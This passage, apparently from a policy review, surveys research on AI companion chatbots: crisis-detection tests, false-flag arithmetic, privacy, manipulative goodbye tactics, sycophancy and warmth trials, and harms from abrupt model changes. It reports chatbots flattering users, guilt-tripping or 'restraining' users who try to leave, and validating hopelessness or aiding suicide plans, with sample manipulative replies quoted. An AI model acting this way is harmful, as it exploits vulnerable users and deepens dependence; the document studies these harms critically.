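The standard was demanding, calling for more than a gentle suggestion in eight of the nine scenarios. GPT-5.5 scored only 3% against it but suggested some support in 71% of the conversations. Other experts might have set a lower standard, but that would not explain why every model did worse when the same remarks were spread out, since the support workers hardly changed their expectations.

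Peart and colleagues suggest that developers may have focused on explicit crises because these are easier to define, test and defend in court. The state laws encourage this by requiring a response only when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm. A company could comply with both laws and still miss a user who gradually reveals psychosis or domestic abuse.

The tests used developer access, which lacks some of the safeguards in consumer apps. Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, put 30 questions about suicide to five chatbots, 100 times through developer access and 100 times through the consumer apps. The models directly answered questions that clinicians had rated as very high risk 24.8% of the time through developer access and 4.6% of the time in the consumer apps.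 ChatGPT may therefore do better than GPT-5.5 did in the London scenarios, but a small companion app that uses developer access without adding its own safeguards may not.

### Companion apps in a simulated crisis

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority tested products that people actually use. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) had a language model play six people, from teenagers to an elderly widow, who were thinking about suicide or planning it. They ran 960 conversations of 20 turns each. Another model, GPT-5.4, then flagged harmful behaviour in the chatbots' replies, such as agreeing with a user's hopelessness, discouraging contact with other people or helping with a plan.

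| Chatbot | Conversations with five or more harmful flags |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

The bully character is not typical of ordinary companions, but the friend and therapist characters did about as badly. The bully's conversations with the widow, an adult whom an age gate would have let in, drew the most flags for harm. Detection also got worse as the danger grew. Character.AI's characters fully recognised the risk in 62% to 88% of conversations about suicidal thoughts, but in only 17% to 28% once the user had a plan.

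Grok recognised suicide risk in 85% of conversations but still produced many harmful replies. A law that only required companies to detect suicidal users would not address this failure.

Nobody checked GPT-5.4's flags against human judgements of the same conversations. Six experts reviewed the definitions it used, which is a weaker test. The model may also have favoured OpenAI's product. These problems probably can't explain the gap between 10% and 90%, but they make the exact rates less reliable. The simulated users were Singaporean, so the results don't show whether the apps comply with California's law.

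Many people will refuse a referral, so what the chatbot does next also matters. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. In 99.7% of them, the chatbot recommended outside help in its first reply to a disclosure of suicidal thoughts. The simulated user then declined up to ten times. Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always stopped recommending help after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash nearly always continued through all ten. In each of the five product lines with two versions, the newer version stopped recommending help sooner.

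Persistence in recommending help isn't obviously better. Someone who has refused a hotline nine times is unlikely to welcome a tenth mention, and the Claude models kept asking about the user's safety after they stopped doing so. However, chatbots that stopped recommending help sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. Only 2% of the replies that urged users to seek help asked what was stopping them. Asking that seems more useful than repeating a phone number or dropping the subject.

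### Whether a referral changes what people do

These tests measure what chatbots write, and no study seems to have followed real users to find out whether a chatbot's referral prevents suicide attempts. The closest evidence comes from crisis lines and online self-tests.

About 3,800 people a month take an anonymous test for suicidal thoughts on the Dutch suicide prevention helpline's website. Some 70% have severe scores, but fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline. In *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024) tried to raise that share in a randomised trial of 1,222 people with severe suicidal thoughts and little wish to make contact. Half received a message that addressed their own reason for hesitating, such as the belief that their problems weren't serious enough. The others received general advice.

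Among those who finished, 33.1% of the first group and 35.7% of the second used the helpline link, a difference that was not significant. The tailored message did make people say they were more likely to make contact later. The trial can't show whether either message was better than none, but it suggests that asking about barriers may not be enough if the follow-up is a short automated text.

Referrals made by people also often fail. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, a systematic review, describes a study of 654 callers whom an American crisis line referred to health care. About 42% followed through, with a rate of 77% among those already in treatment and 26% among the rest. In *The Impact of a Messenger-Based Psychosocial Chat Counseling Service on Further Help-Seeking*, 49% of young people said they had contacted the service or person that a counsellor recommended. Neither figure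 shows how many would have sought help without the referral.

Some evidence suggests that crisis lines save lives. The United States introduced a short national number, 988, in July 2022. *988 lifeline tied to 11% drop in youth suicide deaths* (Becker's Behavioral Health) reports that 35,529 people aged 15 to 34 had died by suicide by December 2024, 11% fewer than researchers expected from earlier trends. In the ten states where answered calls grew most, the reduction was 18.2%. This pattern is consistent with the line helping, though *Launch of 988 hotline linked with drop in suicide deaths* (Health Policy Institute of Ohio, 2026) reports that the researchers couldn't be certain that 988 was the only cause. Giving the number takes little effort and may save a life, which is reason enough to require it, but a user who has received it may still be at risk.

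### What a flag is worth

Suppose a service has a million users, of whom 0.15%, or 1,500, are at acute risk in a given week. Its detector flags 90% of those at risk (its sensitivity) and leaves 99% of the other users unflagged (its specificity). These accuracy rates are invented.

| | At acute risk | Not at acute risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
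| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1,350 of the 11,335 flags (about 12%) are correct. As with age checks, a small error rate in a much larger group produces many false flags. OpenAI makes the same point about its own system, comparing it to a test for a rare disease.

For each person the detector correctly flags, it wrongly flags about 7.4 others. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens next.

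| Response | If the flag is wrong | If the flag is right |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot asks how the user is and offers a crisis line | Mild annoyance | The user may accept help |
| An employee reads the conversation | A stranger sees intimate messages | The employee can judge how serious it is |
| The company alerts a chosen contact | Embarrassment and needless worry | Someone the user trusts can check on them |
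| The company locks the account | The user loses a companion for no reason | The user may lose a confidant in a crisis |
| The company calls the police | A frightening and possibly dangerous visit | Officers may save the user's life, or make the crisis worse |

If a detector wrongly flags seven people for every one who may be suicidal, offering help to all eight is reasonable because it only annoys the seven, but mistakenly sending police to seven homes is much more serious. Locking users out is hard to justify even with a perfect detector, because losing access could harm the people it correctly identifies. Stopping one harmful character or story and leaving the user with a safer version of the chatbot would make more sense.

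False flags also accumulate. OpenAI's 0.15% is a weekly figure, so the detector would assess the same users every week. If its mistakes were random, it would flag about 41% of users who were never at risk at least once in a year. In practice, it would probably flag the same people repeatedly, which is worse for them.

Human review makes stronger responses easier to defend. If reviewers confirmed 90% of the correct flags and 5% of the wrong ones, 1,215 people at risk and 499 others would remain flagged, so 71% of the remaining flags would be right. But the number of at-risk people missed would rise from 150 to 285. For a service with 100 million users, reviewers would have to read more than 1.1 million conversations a week.

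A sensitivity of 90% may also be an overestimate. Peart and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. Staff had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk at their last contact. Predicting a death months ahead is harder than noticing that someone is in crisis now, but the figure is still a reason not to treat an unflagged user as safe.

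### Surveillance and concealment

A detector has to process everyone's conversations to find the few people at risk. The chatbot already processes each message to answer it, so a classifier that keeps no record adds little intrusion. The intrusion is much greater if the company stores a risk score or lets employees read the chat. According to the states that objected to Character.AI's proposed sale, the data in that sale included the scores it had attached to flagged users. A law that requires detection should also limit how long companies keep the results and ban their sale.

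Users who know about the detector may hide what they feel. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 adults who had sought emotional support from AI and had recently had mental health problems. Those with more severe conditions were less likely to want the chatbot to escalate a crisis. Most respondents were already receiving clinical care. Their most common reason for turning to AI was that they didn't want to burden other people, and an alert to a relative could create that burden.

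People may also confide in a chatbot because no human is listening. Peart and colleagues describe an experiment in which people talked to a virtual interviewer. Those who believed it was fully automated were less afraid to disclose things and showed sadness more intensely than those who thought a person was involved. Users could therefore become less open if a company adds human reviewers.

People will probably conceal more if they expect the police than if they expect a question and a phone number. If fear of the police led 500 of the 1,500 people at risk to say nothing revealing, the detector in the example would find 900 of them instead of 1,350. A forceful response can therefore make the detector miss more people, including some who would have accepted a gentler one.

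### Mental illness, fiction and the right to take risks

Detection could also lead to worse service for people with mental illness. A woman who mentions her bipolar disorder while planning a holiday might get colder replies from then on, and a man who has had passing thoughts of suicide for years might trigger a flag every week. Companies can reduce this unfairness by acting on signs of current danger, not on a diagnosis alone. They can also choose responses that add support without taking anything away, so that a mistaken flag does less harm.

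A detector may also miss some groups more often than others. Peart and colleagues cite an American survey in which men reported more anger attacks, substance misuse and risk-taking than women. When researchers counted these alongside the standard symptoms of depression, about a third of men and a third of women met the criteria. A classifier trained mainly on expressions of sadness could miss many depressed men. Companies should therefore measure missed cases separately by sex, age and language, as NIST does for some errors in face scans.

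Roleplay makes false flags more common. A user whose character says farewell before a doomed battle may write sentences that look like a suicide note. If dark stories lowered the detector's specificity from 99% to 95%, it would wrongly flag about 50,000 of the million users, and fewer than 3% of its flags would be correct. Ignoring fiction would be dangerous, because a user may express real despair through a character. The chatbot can briefly pause the story to ask whether the user is all right, which is less disruptive than a lockout that could destroy a story someone has been writing for months.

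Some adults will object to even these measures. The law lets them drink too much, end friendships and spend every evening with a chatbot, and many want to discuss death without someone trying to manage them. This is a strong objection to compulsory limits on dependence, because the danger is gradual and the user may reasonably prefer the companion to the alternatives. It is a weaker objection to an offer of help, which the user can decline. Protecting vulnerable people can also protect their freedom. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the purpose of the EU bans as preserving people's ability to make their own decisions, and a chatbot that feeds a delusion or exploits despair undermines that ability.

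A companion service could also let adults choose in advance what should happen if they seem suicidal or start talking all night, and who should be told, as they do when they name a Trusted Contact. Without such consent, a company should contact someone outside the conversation only when a trained person judges that a life is in immediate danger.

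## Protections that apply to every user

Safeguards that apply to every user can help people a distress detector would miss. A companion service can stop its characters from pressing people to stay, limit flattery and claims to need the user, add reminders and breaks, and let users set their own limits if they wish. But these measures also affect users who were never at risk, some of whom love the companion as it is.

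### Pressure to stay

People often say goodbye to a companion, so the app can detect that they are about to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found that users said goodbye in 12% to 23% of conversations across three sets of chats. To test how six popular apps responded, they had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with a companion and say goodbye. They collected 200 replies from each app and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics.

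PolyBuzz used at least one tactic in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.AI in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. Flourish, a wellness app, used none. The widely quoted average of 37% excludes Flourish.

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person received a randomly assigned reply and could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

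| Tactic | Reply in the experiment | Share of the apps' manipulative replies | Average time spent after the reply | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A friendly goodbye | | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Hinting at something worth staying for | "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Restraint | Grabs the user by the arm | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Pressure to answer | Complains about not getting an answer | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
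| Saying it is too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Claiming to be hurt | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Not tested | 3% | | |

Every tactic kept people chatting longer. The hint did so by making them curious, and the other tactics by making some of them angry enough to write back, rather than by making the chat more enjoyable. In three quarters of 250 conversations where people replied, they said again that they were leaving. In a second experiment, the hint worked as well after five minutes of chat as after 15, so it doesn't depend on an established relationship.

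The experiment is probably better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size in ordinary use. Participants said goodbye because the researchers told them to, and they had never talked to the companion before. Someone who hears the same hint every night may learn to ignore it.

A ban on these replies would still be one of the easier rules to enforce. A regulator could repeat the audit by sending each app 200 goodbyes and counting the replies that try to stop the user from leaving. Flourish's record suggests that compliance is technically possible.

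### Flattery and claims of need

Flattery is harder to regulate because it can run through a whole conversation. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from an online forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. In 51% of cases, on average, the models told the writers they were not at fault.

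The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a flattering or a non-flattering chatbot. On seven-point scales, those who got the flattering one felt about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to make amends. They also trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A company that judges its chatbot by user ratings will therefore tend to keep the flattery.

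Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, looked for longer-term effects. They randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to three weeks of personal conversations with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. People with the flattering chatbot were less satisfied with their social interactions than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent as much time with others. The difference was small, the measure was exploratory, and the researchers chose topics on which uncritical support was likely to be bad advice. But the main effects were no stronger among people with weak social ties, which favours a limit for everyone over one that protects only isolated users.

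Warmth can create attachment even without flattery. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) identified a pattern in a model's internal activity that made it seek a relationship with the user, for example by joking, claiming feelings or showing interest in a bond. They strengthened or weakened this pattern to make five versions of the model, from cold to very warm. Each of 2,028 British adults then talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

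Warmer versions of the model left people sadder when conversations ended (by 6 points out of 100) and more likely to see the model as a friend (by 14 points) than cooler versions did. They also made people slightly more likely to believe that AI is conscious. Emotional and social health did not improve.

Kirk and colleagues treated wanting the model more but liking it less over the month as a sign of dependency. Of all participants, 23% showed this pattern. For every 23 people who had a warmer version instead of a cooler one, about one more person showed it. The pattern isn't a diagnosis, and the conversations were short.

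Users became most attached to models that were moderately warm, and the typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to that level. A rule against extreme declarations of love would therefore miss the behaviour that produces the most attachment. Access to earlier conversations had little effect on attachment, so restricting a companion's memory may achieve less than making it express less desire for a relationship.

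Some companions also say they need the user. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* lists Replika's expressions of intense need among the features that may encourage dependence. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), one user told a companion, "I feel really guilty that I haven't spent as much time with you".

A ban on all claims of feeling would ruin a lot of harmless fiction, such as a story in which a ghost says it is lonely. The trouble starts when a character uses its feelings to influence whether the real user logs off, pays or sees friends. A rule could allow characters to have feelings but forbid the service from using them this way. That distinction is easy to apply to a ghost story but much harder with a simulated girlfriend, because the relationship with the user is the whole story.

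Companions can also be too cold. At the end of the month, participants in the British trial could say goodbye to their model, and 44% did. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 16% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions. A companion can respond kindly when a user says goodbye without asking them to stay.

### Reminders and breaks

New York and Washington require companion chatbots to remind users every three hours in a long conversation that they are talking to AI, according to MultiState. These reminders cost little and reach everyone, but few users think they are talking to a person. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes a "dual consciousness" in which people know that the chatbot can't care about them but still feel connected to it.

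The public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that reminding users that they're talking to a chatbot may harm them. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their opinion paper. People often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them, so a reminder may not weaken their attachment to it. It may also make an isolated person feel more alone. One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* was already sad to be talking to an AI because she felt she had nobody else.

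Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also fear that reminding suicidal users that a chatbot isn't human could encourage them to try to join it in its world. They cite the final message of a young person who died, which expressed that wish. One message can't show that reminders cause suicidal thoughts, and no trial appears to have measured how reminders affect companion users' dependence or distress. Until one does, it seems safer to tell users that the chatbot isn't human at the start and whenever they ask than to interrupt a painful conversation on a timer.

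Telling users how long they have been chatting would correct those who have lost track of time. In *To Stop or Not to Stop* (2026), the longer people had already been on their phones, the longer they went on using them, possibly because they misjudged the time.

The better evidence for breaks comes from other apps. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) describes a field experiment with 280 people in which a short wait before an app opened, with an option to cancel, cut openings by 57% over six weeks. Smartwatch prompts also reduced screen time at first, but the effect shrank within two weeks. *Safety Nudges* (2026) cautions that people pay less attention to security warnings the more often they see them.

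A pause before opening an app may work well for people who check it 40 times a day out of habit. It would help much less for someone who opens a companion app once in the evening and stays until one in the morning. That person needs a stopping point during the conversation, preferably between scenes.

### Limits that users set for themselves

A companion service could let users set spending limits or bar themselves from its app without learning their identities. Few gamblers set spending limits, but hundreds of thousands in Britain have barred themselves from gambling sites altogether. Nobody appears to have tested either tool on companion users, so the details have to be inferred from how people use these apps.

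Users could set a daily time limit or an hour when access ends. A stricter limit should take effect immediately, but a looser one only after a day or so, so that a tired user can't undo the limit late at night. A warning 15 minutes before the cutoff would give them time to finish a scene.

Self-exclusion raises a problem for companion services that it doesn't raise for casinos, because users who bar themselves leave behind a character and perhaps two years of shared history. If the service deletes them, the most attached users have a strong reason never to sign up for self-exclusion. If the service keeps them, users still have a reason to come back. The best arrangement is probably to lock the companion for a period that the user chooses, and to offer deletion as a separate decision.

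### When a company changes or withdraws a companion

Almost any new safeguard changes something people are already attached to. In early 2023, Replika tightened its age checks and removed erotic roleplay for everyone, as *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) describes. Companions that had flirted with their users the day before began replying, "let's change the subject".

*Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that the company gave no warning and that users described their companions as "lobotomized". Posts related to mental health rose from 0.13% to 0.65% of those on Replika's main forum, a fivefold increase, though this amounts to about five extra posts in every thousand. The companions kept their names and faces, but many users felt that their companion was no longer the same one.

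Changes made for technical reasons have had similar effects. *Companion AI and Ethical Design* (2026) reports that Replika users grieved after an update in December 2020 wiped their shared history. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users complained that the new model had forgotten their rapport, and the company soon brought GPT-4o back for paying customers, according to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026). *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) summarises a study of 54,861 posts and seven surveys that covered the 2023 Replika change and the GPT-5 launch. After these changes, people wrote more negatively, used more language of loss and more often wanted the old version back.

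*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence, covering 30 cases in which a company altered, restricted or shut down a companion. Safety or regulation was a reason in half of them. For the 19 cases with enough data, the researchers used software to classify 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from before and after the change.

The odds of a post expressing suicidal thoughts rose by 11.5% on average, and the odds of it expressing anxiety by 10.1%. If 1% of posts had expressed suicidal thoughts before, about 1.1% would afterwards. The margin of error for the rise in suicidal expression included zero. The increase was larger when the company took away something the relationship depended on. Loneliness rose more when the company offered users no practical help with the change.

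These figures measure what people post, and upset users may post more after a change. Do and colleagues also chose many of their cases partly because users had complained. The results are good evidence of distress in these communities, but we can't use them to estimate how many people became ill.

Companies could easily handle such changes better. In 20 of the 30 cases they gave users no adequate notice, and in 22 they offered no practical support. A gradual change would need several things:

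- The company would announce what will change and when. Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which a warning reduced feelings of loss, especially among more attached users.
- Users could keep the old version for a while alongside the new one.
- They could export their conversations, as the maker of the chatbot Pi allowed.
- They would have a chance to say goodbye before anything disappeared.

*"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) proposes companions with a built-in life cycle, so that users know from the start that the relationship will end. This might prevent some grief, but a user who wants a permanent companion will probably choose another app.

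A company that controls its own model could also reduce warmth in small steps over several weeks, using the technique from the British trial. Participants gradually came to like the cooler versions more. But they had never known a warmer one, so people might not accept the same change in a companion they love. It would be safer to apply new limits on warmth to new companions first.

Companies should make some changes to a character without advance notice. If a character encourages self-harm, for example, the company should stop that the same day, because waiting would leave users in danger. It can usually do so without changing the character's name, memories or manner of speaking.

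### An isolated man of 35

Suppose a 35-year-old man lives alone and spends every night from nine until one, or 1,460 hours a year, in a fantasy story with the same companion chatbot. He sleeps badly and has stopped answering his sister's messages, but he has never told the chatbot about either.

Research gives some reason to worry about him. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among people with small social networks who seek emotional support from companions. HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes a two-year study in which companions comforted people but could draw them away from important relationships. Neither result shows whether this man would be better off without his story.

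| Safeguard | What it would do for him | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Age gate | Confirm that he is an adult and let him in | Everything that happens afterwards |
| Distress detector | Offer him a crisis line if he says he wants to die | The lost sleep and the unanswered messages |
| Ban on pressure to stay | Let him leave at one o'clock without an argument | The four hours before he says goodbye |
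| Limits on flattery and claims of need | Stop the character from saying that it needs him more than his sister does | The pull of a good story |
| Reminder of time spent | Tell him at midnight that he has been there for three hours | He can dismiss it, and may soon stop noticing it |
| Limit he sets himself | End the story at eleven | It works only if he sets it and doesn't open another app |

A detector could also mistake his character's death for a crisis, and his hours alone wouldn't prove that he is dependent.

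The ban on manipulative goodbyes would save him little time. Even if the most effective tactic kept him for an extra 82 seconds every night, as it did in the experiment, it would add only about eight hours a year, less than 1% of his total. A two-hour limit that he chose and kept would save 730 hours a year. The universal protections would make the service more honest and easier to leave, but they wouldn't give him a reason to leave. He probably needs another person for that, such as his sister or a trained caller who asks how he is doing.

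### Whether adults should be free to choose intense fiction

Many adults want fiction that is, or appears to be, bad for them. Someone may enjoy a jealous vampire character who begs them to stay, and the law doesn't stop people from reading novels about obsessive love late into the night. The evidence of harm is also mixed. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes a 21-day trial with 183 people in which daily chats with a companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships compared with word games, and the word games were more habit-forming.

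This objection is weak against a ban on manipulative goodbyes if the ban applies only when the user steps outside the story. A vampire character can still plead within a scene, but once the user writes that they have to go to bed, the service should let them leave. Reminders of time spent and limits that users choose also don't interfere with the fiction.

The objection is much stronger against limits on flattery. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people briefly tried three chatbots without being told how they differed, and 54.6% chose the flattering one, mostly because they felt it understood them best and was easy to talk to. The researchers conclude that offering a choice of styles is unlikely to be enough and that developers must change the models. That follows if the goal is to minimize flattery, but a loss of a fifth of a point on a seven-point scale is too small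 to justify overruling an adult. It does justify a less flattering default that users can change, since many people never chose flattery.

### Whether companies can afford to let people go

Companion apps have a commercial reason to keep people chatting, especially if they sell advertising or extra features. Flourish, the only one of the six audited apps that never pressured anyone, was also the only one that sold no premium add-ons at the time, so its record can't show that avoiding pressure is profitable.

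Manipulation can also lose a company customers, but the risk depends on the tactic. De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 people a goodbye from an invented company's companion app and asked how likely they would be to stop using it. The average was 74 out of 100 when the companion grabbed the user's arm, 46 when it gave a neutral reply, and 43 when it hinted at "one more thing". The hint was the tactic that kept people longest, yet it did not detectably increase how likely they said they were to leave. Fear of losing customers may lead companies to remove the crudest manipulation but keep the most effective kind.

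In the British trial, people initially found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the others, but the gap shrank to 4 points over 20 sessions. A company that tests new designs in single conversations will therefore overestimate how much its users value a needy companion. But the warmer versions also made people more interested in having an AI companion in future, which would be good for business.

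If only one company gives up these techniques, it may lose users to competitors that keep them. A law that applies to every service would remove much of that disadvantage, which is a good reason to require the change instead of asking companies to make it voluntarily.
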